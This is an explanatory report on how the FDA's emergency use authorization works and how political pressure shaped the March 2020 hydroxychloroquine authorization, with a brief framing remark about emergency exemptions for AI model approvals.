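# FDA emergency use authorization under political pressure during COVID-19, and what it implies for AI safety approvals

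## How emergency use authorization works and which standard it replaces

An emergency use authorization (EUA) lets people use a medical product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, or use an approved product for an unapproved purpose, while a formal emergency declaration is in force. The FDA can grant one on much weaker evidence than an ordinary approval requires. Before 2020 it had used the power against threats such as Ebola, Zika and nerve agents, but it used it on a much larger scale during COVID-19. In *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, the law professors Parasidis, Berman and Zettler counted more than 400 EUAs between 4 February 2020 and 8 March 2021, for tests, ventilators, drugs and vaccines. Some came shortly after the White House had publicly urged the FDA to act, and some of the products later turned out to be unsafe or ineffective. Any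 government that requires approval before the release of an advanced AI model will also have to decide whether an emergency can relax the requirement, and who can declare one.

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose head, the Secretary, sits in the president's cabinet. The department helps choose who runs the agency. HHS (2026) announced in September that it had selected four senior FDA leaders. Most of the scientists who review products are career officials, meaning permanent civil servants, while the FDA commissioner and the Secretary are political officials whom the president can dismiss at any time.

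Congress gave the emergency power to the Secretary, who has delegated it to the FDA. In practice, the commissioner or someone the commissioner designates signs each authorization. The Secretary can still overturn an FDA decision about a product, though secretaries have rarely done so, according to Parasidis and colleagues.

### Ordinary approval, and the ways around it

Normally, a company may sell a drug, device or biological product (such as a vaccine or blood product) only after the FDA has approved, cleared or licensed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018) covers the few exceptions. A drug's manufacturer must show safety through adequate tests and effectiveness through "substantial evidence", which legally means evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. If the evidence falls short, the FDA must refuse approval.

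The usual study of this kind is a randomized trial. Suppose a computer randomly assigns 1,000 consenting hospital patients, half to a new drug plus usual care and half to usual care alone. The two groups will be alike in age, severity of illness and everything else, apart from random variation. If 80 patients die in the drug group and 120 in the other, the researchers can credit the difference to the drug, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Without random assignment they could not, because doctors might have given the drug mostly to patients who were going to recover anyway.

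Using treatments before they are tested in trials can leave their effects unknown, as happened with Ebola. In 2014, two Americans survived Ebola after receiving an experimental treatment, and demand for unproven treatments rose around the world. Six years later, the physicians Jesse Goodman and Luciana Borio, whom Parasidis and colleagues quote, wrote that it was still unknown whether other experimental Ebola treatments had helped or harmed patients.

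Patients could get unproven treatments outside trials long before EUAs existed. Under expanded access, the FDA lets a company supply an investigational product to patients who have a serious disease and no comparable alternative. The potential benefits must justify the risks, and supplying the product must not interfere with trials. Some COVID-19 patients received the antiviral remdesivir this way before it had an EUA. Expanded access usually has no comparison group, so many people can be treated without establishing whether the treatment works.

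Off-label use is simpler. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors may generally prescribe it for another without further federal permission. A review from May 2020 found that doctors had already tried dozens of existing drugs on COVID-19 patients.

Parasidis and colleagues give two practical reasons to seek an EUA for a drug that doctors can already prescribe off-label. Without one, the federal government could not stockpile the drug for the off-label use and distribute it through the Strategic National Stockpile, its emergency reserve of medical supplies. Manufacturers and health workers might also lack protection from lawsuits. Companies with a wholly unapproved product have a commercial reason too, since the FDA limits what they may charge under expanded access but not under an EUA.

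### Why Congress accepted weaker evidence

The EUA grew out of two failed attempts to run emergency programmes under research rules. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the Department of Defense wanted to give troops a nerve gas pretreatment and a botulism vaccine, neither of which had FDA approval for that use. It could legally do so only under the rules for clinical trials, which normally require each recipient's informed consent. The FDA waived consent for combat conditions and a federal appeals court upheld the waiver, but some veterans later suspected that the products had contributed to their unexplained illnesses.

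In 2001, after the anthrax letter attacks, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offered postal workers a vaccine under a research protocol, but few took it. John Casciotti writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's Emergency Use Authorization* that many read the consent form as a liability waiver for a medical experiment. He is a retired government lawyer who represented the Defense Department on some of the emergency use legislation, so his account is partly an insider's defence of it.

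President George W. Bush proposed new legislation in January 2003. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce explained in its report that existing law did not allow the rapid deployment of a product, even if it was highly promising and the only therapy available. The reasoning was that withholding a good drug for the months a trial takes kills people, just as releasing a bad one does. In an attack with anthrax or nerve gas, the emergency might be over before the trial ended. Researchers also cannot ethically expose volunteers to a lethal agent to test whether an antidote works.

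That last point applies poorly to a pandemic. COVID-19 was as urgent as an attack, but proof was much easier to get because researchers could enrol large numbers of existing patients in trials without deliberately exposing anyone to the virus. Parasidis and colleagues warn that EUAs in general can slow enrolment by making a treatment easy to get outside trials.

Congress created the emergency use power in November 2003 for military emergencies only, and widened it in the Project BioShield Act of July 2004. The first use involved the anthrax vaccine, which the military had required service members to take since 1998. The military feared airborne anthrax, but the FDA had approved the vaccine for anthrax caught through the skin. Six service members sued, and a federal court stopped the programme because the Defense Department had obtained neither their consent nor a presidential waiver. The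 FDA then issued its first EUA, for the vaccine, and the vaccinations resumed. Based on this history, Parasidis and colleagues describe the mechanism as to some extent political from the beginning.

### From threat to authorization

The power to authorize emergency use now comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code. Several officials have to act before a product reaches a patient.

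The process begins with a determination that a threat exists, and there are four kinds:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that there is a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent.
- The Secretary of Defense can make a similar finding about risks to US forces. Since 2017 this has also covered other agents that pose an imminent threat to soldiers' lives.
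- The HHS Secretary can determine that a disease or agent creates a public health emergency affecting national security or the health of Americans abroad.
- Homeland Security can identify a "material threat" serious enough to have such effects.

For the first three, a significant potential for an emergency is enough. Nothing needs to have happened yet.

On that basis, the HHS Secretary may issue an emergency declaration, a formal statement that circumstances justify EUAs for a certain class of products. The FDA cannot act under section 564 without one. For COVID-19, Secretary Alex Azar made the determination on 4 February 2020 and issued four declarations based on it. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page dates them to 4 February for diagnostic tests, 2 March for respirators, 24 March for other devices and 27 March for drugs and biological products. A notice in the Federal Register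 (2020), the government's official journal, records that the first COVID-19 drug authorization took effect on 28 March.

A recent case shows how the roles divide. According to HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026), the Secretary of War (the current title of the Secretary of Defense) determined on 15 July 2026 that US forces faced a heightened risk of attack. On 31 August the HHS Secretary declared that this justified emergency use of certain painkillers for casualties. The FDA commissioner could consider particular drugs only after that declaration.

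The next step is a request to the FDA. Section 564 prescribes no form of application, so the FDA set out its expectations in its guidance *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017). Companies and government bodies can both submit requests, and the FDA expected many to come from other parts of government. It recommends that the requester summarize the available information on the product's safety, effectiveness, risks, manufacturing and alternatives. In a fast-moving emergency, the FDA will accept data in whatever form the requester can manage, though gaps can lead to delay or refusal. The FDA says it can decide within hours or days if it has seen the data in advance.

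Before deciding, the FDA consults the directors of the National Institutes of Health and the CDC, and the HHS official in charge of preparedness, as far as circumstances allow. To authorize the product, it must conclude that the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that the product meets the evidence test, and that no adequate, approved and available alternative exists. Even if it reaches those conclusions, it may decline to authorize the product.

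Emergency use authorization comes with conditions. For an unapproved product, the FDA must ensure, as far as practicable, that doctors and patients know the product has only emergency authorization, its known risks and benefits, and how much remains unknown. Patients must also be told that they can refuse it. Makers must keep records, and adverse events must be reported. The FDA may also restrict who distributes the product, who administers it and which patients receive it, or require that data be collected on how well it works.

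The rules are looser when an EUA covers a new use of an approved drug. The duty to inform doctors and patients remains, but the FDA can choose whether to require adverse-event reporting and record-keeping. It may not use the EUA to restrict supply of the drug for its approved purpose. Use within the terms of any EUA does not count as a clinical investigation, so hospitals can treat patients quickly, without a research protocol. But nobody has to set up a comparison group, so doctors may learn very little even from thousands of treated patients.

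The FDA must periodically review each EUA in force and may revise or revoke it if the emergency has passed, the product no longer meets the criteria, or a change is otherwise needed to protect public health or safety. In October 2025, for example, the FDA published *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) while the underlying emergency declaration stayed in place. The FDA must publish every authorization and revocation, with its reasons, in the Federal Register and, since 2022, on its website.

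### What "may be effective" means

Under the evidence test for emergency use, the FDA must conclude that "it is reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective", and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Read literally, this does not require the FDA to think the product probably works. In its 2017 guidance, the FDA acknowledged that the test requires a lower level of evidence than approval does. It set no numerical threshold and said it would judge case by case.

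The FDA makes that judgment on the "totality of scientific evidence available", which Congress said includes well-controlled trials only "if available". Under the guidance, the FDA can also consider animal studies, laboratory results, published case reports and trials without a control group. A drug that stops a virus in a dish and has some encouraging case reports could meet this standard if its risks look tolerable. But when a large trial finds no benefit, the FDA has to weigh that result too, and an authorization that was lawful when issued can fail the standard a few months later.

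The comparison of benefits and risks includes potential ones, which gives the FDA a lot of discretion. For a product that nobody has properly tested against the disease, almost all the benefits and many of the risks are potential. Two competent reviewers could read the same file and disagree, and either answer might be lawful. Parasidis and colleagues argue that this discretion makes EUAs more open to political influence than ordinary approvals, especially since emergencies bring heavy pressure to release something quickly. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because the same discretion also allows the FDA to ask for much more than the minimum, or to refuse authorization.

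The requirement that there be no adequate, approved and available alternative is less strict than it sounds. An approved product counts as unavailable if there is not enough of it to meet the need. It counts as inadequate if, for example, some patients are allergic to it, cannot swallow the tablet, or have an infection that may resist it. The requirement has little effect early in an outbreak of a new disease, because no approved treatment exists, but it becomes harder to meet as treatments are approved.

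### Lawsuits

In subsection (i) of section 564, Congress provided that the Secretary's actions under that section "are committed to agency discretion", a phrase with a settled meaning in administrative law. People who challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions but exempts matters that the law commits to the agency's discretion. A patient group that thinks an EUA rests on poor evidence, or a company whose request the FDA has turned down, therefore has little chance of persuading a judge to re-examine the evidence. Courts generally still hear constitutional claims.

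The anthrax litigation suggests how much judicial review the clause removes. Eight days after the court stopped the vaccination programme, the FDA classified the vaccine as safe and effective whatever the route of exposure. That was an ordinary regulatory decision, so the service members could challenge it, and the court threw it out because the FDA had not followed its own procedures. The agency repeated the process, and an appeals court checked whether the second decision was arbitrary before letting it stand. A court would probably not review a decision under section 564 for arbitrariness.

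The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 lets the HHS Secretary shield makers, distributors and health workers from almost all claims by people injured by an emergency product, except claims for wilful misconduct. Azar invoked it for COVID-19, effective 4 February 2020. Injured patients can instead apply to a federal compensation fund, but only within a year of receiving the product. Parasidis and colleagues cite a report that the fund had paid out on about 10 percent of claims.

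Because courts play little part, the main checks on a weak EUA are outside criticism, pressure from Congress and the FDA's willingness to change its mind. This makes the duty to publish reasons more important, because critics need those reasons to assess the decision. The table compares the two systems, using drugs as the example of ordinary approval.

| | Ordinary drug approval | Emergency use authorization |
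|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, plus adequate safety tests | Reasonable belief that the product may work and that benefits outweigh risks; well-controlled trials only "if available" |
| Burden of proof | On the manufacturer; the FDA must refuse if the evidence falls short | Nobody has to prove that the product works; the FDA must reach the required conclusions, and may still refuse |
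| Duration | No end date; withdrawal normally requires notice and the offer of a hearing | Until the FDA revokes it or the emergency declaration ends |
| Conditions | Approved labelling, with extra safety programmes for some drugs | Information for doctors and patients, plus any limits the FDA sets on distributors, prescribers and patients |
| Publicity | The FDA announces approvals and posts its review files for new drugs | Notice of each authorization and revocation, with reasons, in the Federal Register and on the FDA's website |
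| Court review | Judges can set aside arbitrary or procedurally flawed decisions | Committed to agency discretion, with little room for review |

### How an emergency declaration ends

A declaration under section 564 is legally separate from a general public health emergency declaration, which rests on section 319 of the Public Health Service Act and lapses after about 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Azar declared a general emergency for COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, effective from 27 January, and a notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists its many renewals. The COVID-19 EUAs did not expire when that emergency ended on 11 May 2023.

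The COVID-19 authorizations would have been more likely to lapse under the original law. Until 2013, a section 564 declaration expired after one year unless the Secretary renewed it, and in public health cases it depended on a section 319 emergency. Congress removed both limits that year. It replaced the annual expiry with a requirement that, once an EUA had lasted more than a year, the Secretary explain in writing to the product's sponsor what was preventing full approval. It also allowed public health declarations to be based on a significant potential for an emergency. HHS used this provision in March 2023, two months before the general emergency lapsed, when it amended the COVID-19 determination to cover a "significant potential" as well.

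The open-ended design has a reasonable purpose. The HHS Secretary's April 2013 declaration for tests that detect H7N9, a strain of bird flu, still supports EUAs for those tests, and laboratories would gain nothing from losing them between outbreaks. But the exception now continues until a Secretary acts to end it, whereas before 2013 it lapsed unless a Secretary acted to extend it.

On 29 June 2026, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined that the circumstances justifying the COVID-19 declarations no longer existed, and the Federal Register (2026) published two termination notices on 2 July. Document 2026-13374 ends the 27 March 2020 declaration for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027 (Rural Health Information Hub, *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products*, 2026), four years after the general emergency ended. Document 2026-13373 ends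 the three declarations for tests, respirators and other devices on 26 December 2026 (Rural Health Information Hub, *Emergency Use Authorization*, 2026).

HHS said it was ending the emergency use authorizations because approved COVID-19 treatments are now broadly available, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). The delays of 180 days for devices and a year for drugs follow from section 564, which requires the Secretary to give manufacturers enough notice to recover unapproved products or change their labelling.

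The antiviral Paxlovid has had full approval for high-risk adults since May 2023, but its use in patients aged 12 to 17 still depends on an EUA, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* page. The page also lists another antiviral, Lagevrio. Every COVID-19 EUA listed there ends when the declaration does, so manufacturers that want to keep supplying products for those uses will need ordinary approval by 29 June 2027. Patients already taking an unapproved product may continue after that date if their doctor finds it necessary.

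## Hydroxychloroquine, March 2020: the authorization

The first drugs the FDA authorized for COVID-19 were two old malaria medicines, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine. They are chemically similar, and doctors had also long prescribed hydroxychloroquine for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA dates the authorization to 28 March 2020, the day after Secretary Azar issued the emergency declaration for drugs. Eleven days earlier, government scientists had advised waiting for better data, and the President had since promised the drugs to the public.

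Rick Bright gave a detailed account of those days in a whistleblower complaint he filed in May 2020. He had been director of BARDA, the HHS agency for developing emergency medicines, until HHS removed him that April. He filed the complaint on the *Complaint & Disclosure Form* of the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that investigates retaliation against government employees. Bright wanted his job back, so the complaint gives one side of a dispute. But he attached the emails he quoted, and these are better evidence than his recollection of phone calls. The HHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published a separate report on the matter in September 2023.

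### The donated tablets and the scientists' advice

HHS officials were asking about chloroquine before the President promoted it. Bright reported to Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response. On 10 March, Kadlec's chief of staff asked BARDA whether it was considering the drug. A senior BARDA scientist replied that the government's task force on COVID-19 treatments was following the clinical trials but was not enthusiastic. He explained that chloroquine had acted against other microbes in the laboratory, but that this had not turned into a benefit for patients.

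The chief of staff asked again on 17 March and wanted an immediate answer. That afternoon a manager in Kadlec's office told BARDA that Bayer had offered the Strategic National Stockpile three million chloroquine tablets. He asked BARDA's scientists to check Bayer's safety information and added, "This can be a BIG immediate win."

The scientists advised against accepting the tablets. The head of the task force wrote to Bright that the government should first understand whether the drug helped patients. He warned that accepting it could lead to widespread use without any supporting clinical data, and could suggest that officials were not worried about the risks. Another BARDA scientist told Bright that she and her colleagues at BARDA and the FDA agreed to wait for more clinical data. She knew of none showing that chloroquine treated or prevented COVID-19.

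On 18 March, according to the Inspector General's report, the government's expert working group stated that the existing data did not support using the drugs. The same day, the manager in Kadlec's office at HHS wrote that it was time to move on an emergency declaration, which was legally required for an authorization.

### The President's promise and the directive of 23 March

Bayer announced the donation on 19 March and said it was working with US agencies on an emergency authorization. At a White House briefing that day, President Trump said that trials of the drugs were producing "very, very encouraging early results" and that his administration would make them available almost immediately. When the authorization came out, BioPharma Dive noted that he had also spoken as if the FDA had already approved the drug. No randomized trial had shown that either drug worked against COVID-19.

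Over the next few days, HHS and the FDA helped bring in Bayer's tablets from manufacturers and distributors in Pakistan and India. Bright wrote that BARDA still did not know how the government planned to give the tablets to patients, or which agency would request the authorization that Bayer had publicly mentioned.

On 23 March, HHS's general counsel, Robert Charrow, called BARDA's director, Rick Bright, with an instruction that he said had come from the White House through Azar. BARDA was to drop everything and set up, within two days, a nationwide expanded access programme to supply chloroquine outside trials. Charrow had already drafted the consent form. Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison was a prominent Trump donor, would supply an online platform. Patients taking the drug would enter their symptoms in an app instead of seeing a doctor.

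Bright is the only source for that phone call, but emails from the same day support the main points. The FDA's chief counsel, Stacy Amin, urged officials at HHS and the FDA to move quickly on the programme, because the President would announce it that night and she believed the White House wanted it running by the next day. American Oversight, a group that obtains and publishes government records, released another email of 23 March with the subject line "chloroquine updates", in which a White House aide asked an FDA associate commissioner to add a daily update to the information she was sending.

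Bright called his senior staff together within the hour. They had three worries. Nobody knew whether the drug helped COVID-19 patients. It could cause dangerous and sometimes fatal irregular heartbeats, especially when taken with certain other drugs, including some antibiotics. FDA inspectors had never visited the factories in India and Pakistan, so the tablets might be contaminated or contain the wrong dose. Staff from several agencies worked through the next 48 hours looking for a safer plan, such as a small pilot. When Bright told Amin that the details he had were "very sketchy", she answered that the White House would discuss the next morning whether to launch nationally or begin in New York.

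### Why opponents of the drug asked for an EUA

The idea for an EUA came from inside the FDA. On 24 March, Janet Woodcock, the career official who ran the FDA's drug centre, phoned Bright and strongly recommended that BARDA request an EUA in place of the expanded access programme. According to Bright, she reasoned that nobody knew how risky the drug was in COVID-19 patients, and that an EUA could keep it in hospitals, where doctors could watch for side effects and treat them.

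How cautious either route is depends on the terms officials attach to it. Congress created the EUA as a way around the research rules that expanded access follows, but an EUA could still carry strict limits, while HHS leaders wanted an expanded access programme with very few. The table compares the plan described to Bright with what the FDA eventually issued.

| | Expanded access, as HHS leaders proposed it | EUA, as the FDA issued it |
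|---|---|---|
| Setting | Outside hospital | Hospital |
| Supervision | Patients report symptoms in an app | Licensed health workers give the drug on prescription |
| Patients | COVID-19 patients nationwide | Adults and adolescents of at least 50 kg, in hospital with COVID-19 and unable to join a trial |
| Information collected | Whatever patients enter on Oracle's platform | Records and reports of side effects |

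Woodcock and Bright discussed a small Chinese clinical study that came out the same day and found no statistically significant benefit from hydroxychloroquine. Over the following days they persuaded their colleagues to switch to an EUA. Bright called the EUA a compromise meant to rein in the department's leaders. The Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Said To Have Guided Hydroxychloroquine EUA In 'Brokered Compromise'* describes Woodcock's role the same way, but it relies on Bright's complaint, so it does not independently confirm his story.

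The compromise had a weak point from the start, because the EUA governed only the drugs in the federal stockpile and any doctor could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine off-label through an ordinary pharmacy. The EUA's limits mattered more for Bayer's chloroquine, which the FDA had not approved for any purpose, so doctors could not lawfully give it to patients without an EUA or a research protocol.

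On the evidence alone, a refusal would probably have been better, and the FDA was free to refuse. But Azar had reportedly ordered something much broader than an EUA, and Woodcock and Bright could reasonably expect a flat refusal to lead to a looser programme. The drawback of their solution, an EUA, was that patients and doctors could easily mistake it for an FDA judgment that the drugs worked.

FDA staff helped BARDA draft the request and gave it to Bright on the evening of 28 March. He edited the letter to make clear that he was signing on instructions and that the request was not BARDA's idea. Kadlec approved it. According to Bright's complaint, the request was submitted at 11:31 p.m. and the authorization was issued at 12:03 a.m. on 29 March, although the FDA dates both to the 28th.

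FDA staff had been working on the question for days, so the 32 minutes do not measure how long the agency spent reviewing the drugs. The FDA's role in preparing the request is more awkward. One of its senior officials proposed the route, and its staff helped write the application that the agency then granted. The FDA later described the request as part of a collaborative effort across the government. Working this way may be efficient in an emergency, but it leaves nobody outside the process to judge whether the application was any good.

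### The conditions

The FDA attached these conditions:

- Only drugs from the Strategic National Stockpile were covered, and the stockpile was to send them to public health authorities, according to the law firm summary ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Authorizes Emergency Use of Anti-Malarial Drugs from Strategic National Stockpile*.
- A licensed practitioner had to write a prescription, and a licensed health worker had to administer the drug.
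- The patient had to be in hospital with COVID-19 and weigh at least 50 kg.
- Doctors could use the drug only if no clinical trial was available or the patient could not feasibly take part in one.
- There were requirements for labelling, record-keeping and the reporting of side effects.

The FDA also issued a fact sheet for health workers. In it, the FDA suggested 800 milligrams of hydroxychloroquine on the first day and 400 milligrams a day after that, for four to seven days in total. It also told doctors there that the best dose and duration were unknown.

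The EUA controlled who took the drug much more tightly than it controlled the drug's contents. Redica Systems, a company that tracks drug manufacturing compliance, pointed out that the FDA had waived its good manufacturing practice requirements, the rules meant to ensure that every tablet contains what it should. Section 564 permits such waivers, but tablets from uninspected factories were one of Bright's three worries, and the compromise did not address it.

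The rule about clinical trials shows that the FDA recognized a trial as the best place for a patient to receive either drug, because only there would doctors learn something about its safety and effectiveness. Yet the EUA set up no comparison group for the patients treated under it, so their records could not show whether the drug had made any difference.

### The evidence in March

In the authorization, the FDA cited "limited in vitro and anecdotal clinical data in case series", meaning tests on cells in a laboratory and sets of reports on treated patients. According to the FDA memorandum that accompanied the revocation in June 2020, the evidence of benefit consisted of laboratory experiments, one report from China and one study from France.

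In early 2020, Wang et al. found that chloroquine inhibited the new coronavirus in cultured cells, and Liu et al. and Yao et al. found the same for hydroxychloroquine. Such experiments measure the concentration of a drug that cuts viral activity by half. If a safe dose produces that concentration where the virus is growing in the body, the drug is worth testing in people. Yao et al. used a computer model to estimate how much hydroxychloroquine would reach the lungs, and the FDA based its suggested doses partly on their work.

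The experiments gave a reason to run trials, but they could not show that patients would benefit. Cells in a dish have no immune system, no failing lungs and no heart rhythm to disturb. The dose estimate was also uncertain because it relied on assumptions about how the drug moves between blood, tissue and cells. FDA pharmacologists reviewed it again in May and concluded that the suggested doses were unlikely to affect the virus. BARDA's scientist had raised a simpler objection on 10 March, saying that chloroquine had looked promising against other microbes in the laboratory but had then not helped patients.

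In February, Gao, Tian and Yang (2020) published a short letter, *Breakthrough*, reporting that about 100 COVID-19 patients in China had done better on chloroquine than a control group and had cleared the virus sooner. They printed no figures for either group and did not describe the control patients, so readers could not tell whether the two groups were equally ill, whether they received the same care, or how large the difference was. The letter showed that some Chinese researchers believed the drug worked. It was already public on 17 March, when BARDA's scientists wrote that they had no data showing a benefit, so they apparently gave it little or no weight.

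Gautret, Lagier, Parola and colleagues (2020) published a French study, *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, on 20 March, the day after the President's briefing. They analysed 36 patients, 20 of whom took hydroxychloroquine, and swabbed their noses and throats each day. On the sixth day, 14 of the 20 treated patients (70 percent) had no detectable virus, compared with 2 of the 16 untreated patients (12.5 percent). The 14 included all six patients who also took azithromycin, an antibiotic.

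Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large, but many differences between the groups could explain it. The researchers did not assign treatment at random. The untreated patients either had refused the drug or were at other hospitals, so they could have differed from the treated group in how long they had been ill, how much virus they carried at the start, or how their hospital tested them.

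The way the researchers counted patients is a more serious problem. They started 26 people on hydroxychloroquine but left six out of the analysis because they stopped treatment early. Of those six, three had gone into intensive care, one had died, one had left hospital and one had stopped because of nausea. Counting all six as failures lowers the success rate from 70 to 54 percent. That is still well above the rate in the untreated group, but the measure was misleading because it was based on nasal swabs and did not reflect that four of the 26 treated patients had died or gone into intensive care.

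The FDA therefore also had to assume that less virus in the nose and throat would mean fewer deaths or shorter illnesses, which the study did not test. The agency considered this reasonable based on experience with other viral infections, and it was a fair hypothesis.

The journal's publisher and the scientific society that co-owns it retracted the paper in December 2024. They could not establish whether the researchers had obtained ethical approval before enrolling the first patients, whether patients should have been asked for separate consent to azithromycin, or whether the treated and untreated patients had been comparable. Three authors had raised concerns about the methods and conclusions and no longer wanted their names on the paper. The FDA could not have known about the ethics problems in March 2020, but it could see the lack of randomization, the small sample and the missing patients,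 because the paper described all three.

The FDA also gave some weight to treatment guidelines. Guidelines in China and Korea recommended or discussed the drugs, as did experts at several US medical institutions. This showed what doctors were doing but added little evidence of benefit, because the guideline writers had the same few studies to work from.

The FDA had far more information about safety. Millions of people had taken these drugs, and the suggested doses were within the range on the approved labels. The known side effects included eye damage and a delay in the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which can trigger a fatal rhythm. Most patients with lupus or malaria tolerate the drugs well, but it was less clear that patients hospitalized with a severe new infection would, particularly if doctors copied the French combination by adding azithromycin, which can also disturb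 the heart's rhythm.

The FDA was open about how weak this evidence was. In questions and answers for the public, it explained that in some reports every patient had received the drug, and that it was not known whether the drug was why they improved.

The FDA's reviewers were even more candid in their internal review, which BuzzFeed News obtained through a lawsuit. BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020) described the review as the most complete official record of the decision. The reviewers wrote that the authorization rested on "minimal data", stressed the need for controlled trials and listed the drugs' known and suspected risks. They did not explain how or why the FDA had concluded that the potential benefits outweighed those risks.

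The review is also missing from FDA's public collection, *CDER Scientific Review Documents Supporting Emergency Use Authorizations*. This probably doesn't reflect special secrecy, since the earliest reviews in the collection date from November 2020 and the original review for remdesivir, authorized in May, is missing as well. But without it, outsiders had to sue to see the reasoning in the months when the decision mattered most.

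### Was the standard met or stretched?

One defence of the FDA is that the drugs met the EUA's very low standard, which required the agency to find it reasonable to believe that they *may* be effective. Researchers were already testing both drugs in randomized trials, which would have been pointless if nobody thought they might work. Antiviral activity in the laboratory, a few favourable reports and decades of safety data are roughly what Congress had in mind when it told the FDA to consider controlled trials only "if available".

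The other half of the test is harder to defend. To find that the benefits outweighed the risks, the FDA had to compare well-documented risks with a benefit that nobody had measured. This comparison was the part of the decision that most needed an argument. Restricting the drugs to hospitals helped, because it lowered the risk and reserved them for people with more to gain. A short explanation along those lines might have been enough, but the reviewers apparently listed the risks without explaining how they weighed them against the benefit.

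Several former FDA officials thought the agency had given in to political pressure. Luciana Borio, its former acting chief scientist, wrote on Twitter that there was a "total lack of scientific evidence" that the drugs helped, as World Pharma Today reported. Her statement is accurate about controlled evidence but too strong if it means there was no evidence at all. Former FDA executives who had served under Trump and Obama told *Science*, in an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, that the EUA appeared to respond to political advocacy. They said it had undermined the agency's scientific authority and jeopardized the research needed to find out whether the drugs worked. BioCentury's *Despite lack of controlled data, FDA authorizes use of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine* (2020) reported that the FDA had rarely, if ever, approved a drug on anecdotal data alone.

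That comparison is a little unfair, because an EUA is not an approval. The order of events is stronger evidence. On 17 March, scientists at BARDA and the FDA wanted to wait, but by 28 March the FDA had authorized the drugs. The new clinical evidence between those dates was the French paper, which favoured hydroxychloroquine, and the small Chinese study, which did not. The FDA later listed the evidence it had relied on and did not mention the Chinese study.

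The French paper might have changed some of the scientists' minds, but Bright wrote that HHS scientists continued to recommend randomized trials as the best way forward after they received the directive of 23 March. In his account, Woodcock argued that an EUA would protect patients from something worse, not that the evidence had improved.

The FDA had one respectable reason for the authorization that was independent of the White House. Doctors were already prescribing hydroxychloroquine widely for COVID-19, which made it harder for lupus patients and clinical trials to get enough of it. Millions of donated tablets could ease the shortage. That is a sensible reason to release a stockpile, but it is unrelated to whether the drug works, and section 564 does not list it among the criteria for authorization.

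The most likely explanation, which combines the two readings, is that political leaders decided patients would get the drugs, career officials decided how narrow the authorization would be, and the legal standard was loose enough to allow a decision that had already been made. The loose standard explains why the FDA could authorize the drugs, but not why it did so that week, since nothing required the agency to authorize them.

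### Who asked for it: Bright, HHS and the Inspector General

On the day Bright went public, an HHS spokeswoman responded that he had requested the EUA himself (Michigan Public, 2020). In May, after Bright testified to a House committee, Azar told reporters, "Dr. Bright literally signed the application for FDA authorization." BioPharma Dive reported that the department also held Bright responsible for identifying the drug as a possible treatment and securing supplies.

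A point-by-point rebuttal on the website of the Lincoln Policy Group, a Washington consultancy, makes a similar case. It says BARDA itself had listed hydroxychloroquine among a handful of possible antiviral treatments and had recognized that early studies abroad looked promising. An HHS official who had seen some of Bright's emails told Politico that they gave no sign of opposition and suggested the reverse, according to The Millennial Source's *Why was Dr. Rick Bright removed from the COVID-19 response effort?* (2020).

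Much of this is compatible with Bright's account. He agreed that he had signed, but said he did so on orders and as the less dangerous option. An official trying to steer his superiors toward a narrower plan will naturally write emails that sound cooperative. Listing a drug as worth studying is also different from wanting to distribute it. The FDA described the request as a government-wide effort, which fits Bright's account better than the claim that BARDA came up with it alone.

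Bright overstated his position in one respect. In his first public statement, quoted in PBS's *Virus expert claims reprisal for opposing drug Trump touted*, he said he had limited the broad use of drugs that "clearly lack scientific merit". If he already believed that in March, his view conflicted with the request he signed, which the FDA could grant only by finding it reasonable to believe that the drugs might work. He may have had a good motive for signing, but his signature gave the department its best argument against him.

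Bright's removal is a separate question from the authorization. He said HHS punished him for resisting the drugs and for speaking to a journalist in April about plans to distribute them more widely. In May 2020 his lawyers said the Office of Special Counsel had made a threshold finding of unlawful retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigators say whistleblower Rick Bright may have faced retaliation from Trump* (2020). A threshold finding means investigators saw enough to continue, but it does not settle the case. HHS and Bright settled in August 2021, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021).

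The Inspector General's report of September 2023 substantiated the allegation of pressure to make the drugs available but found no violation of law. This gives Bright's central claim independent support, but it also means that the officials who applied the pressure had stayed within the rules.

The two findings are consistent because of how Congress wrote section 564. It does not stop the Secretary, who holds the emergency power, or the White House from telling the FDA which product they want authorized, or how soon. The FDA must still reach the required conclusions about the evidence, but with a test as permissive as "may be effective", an investigator would find it very hard to prove that the agency had reached them unlawfully.

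## Hydroxychloroquine, April 2020: distribution outside the authorization's limits

The authorization's restriction of hydroxychloroquine to hospitals held for about a week. On Saturday 4 April 2020, an adviser to the President told HHS to distribute the drug through pharmacies as well, and senior HHS officials passed the order to the Strategic National Stockpile that weekend. The fullest press account is The Washington Post's *White House sidestepped FDA to distribute hydroxychloroquine to pharmacies, documents show* (2020), which draws on internal emails and on shipping records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

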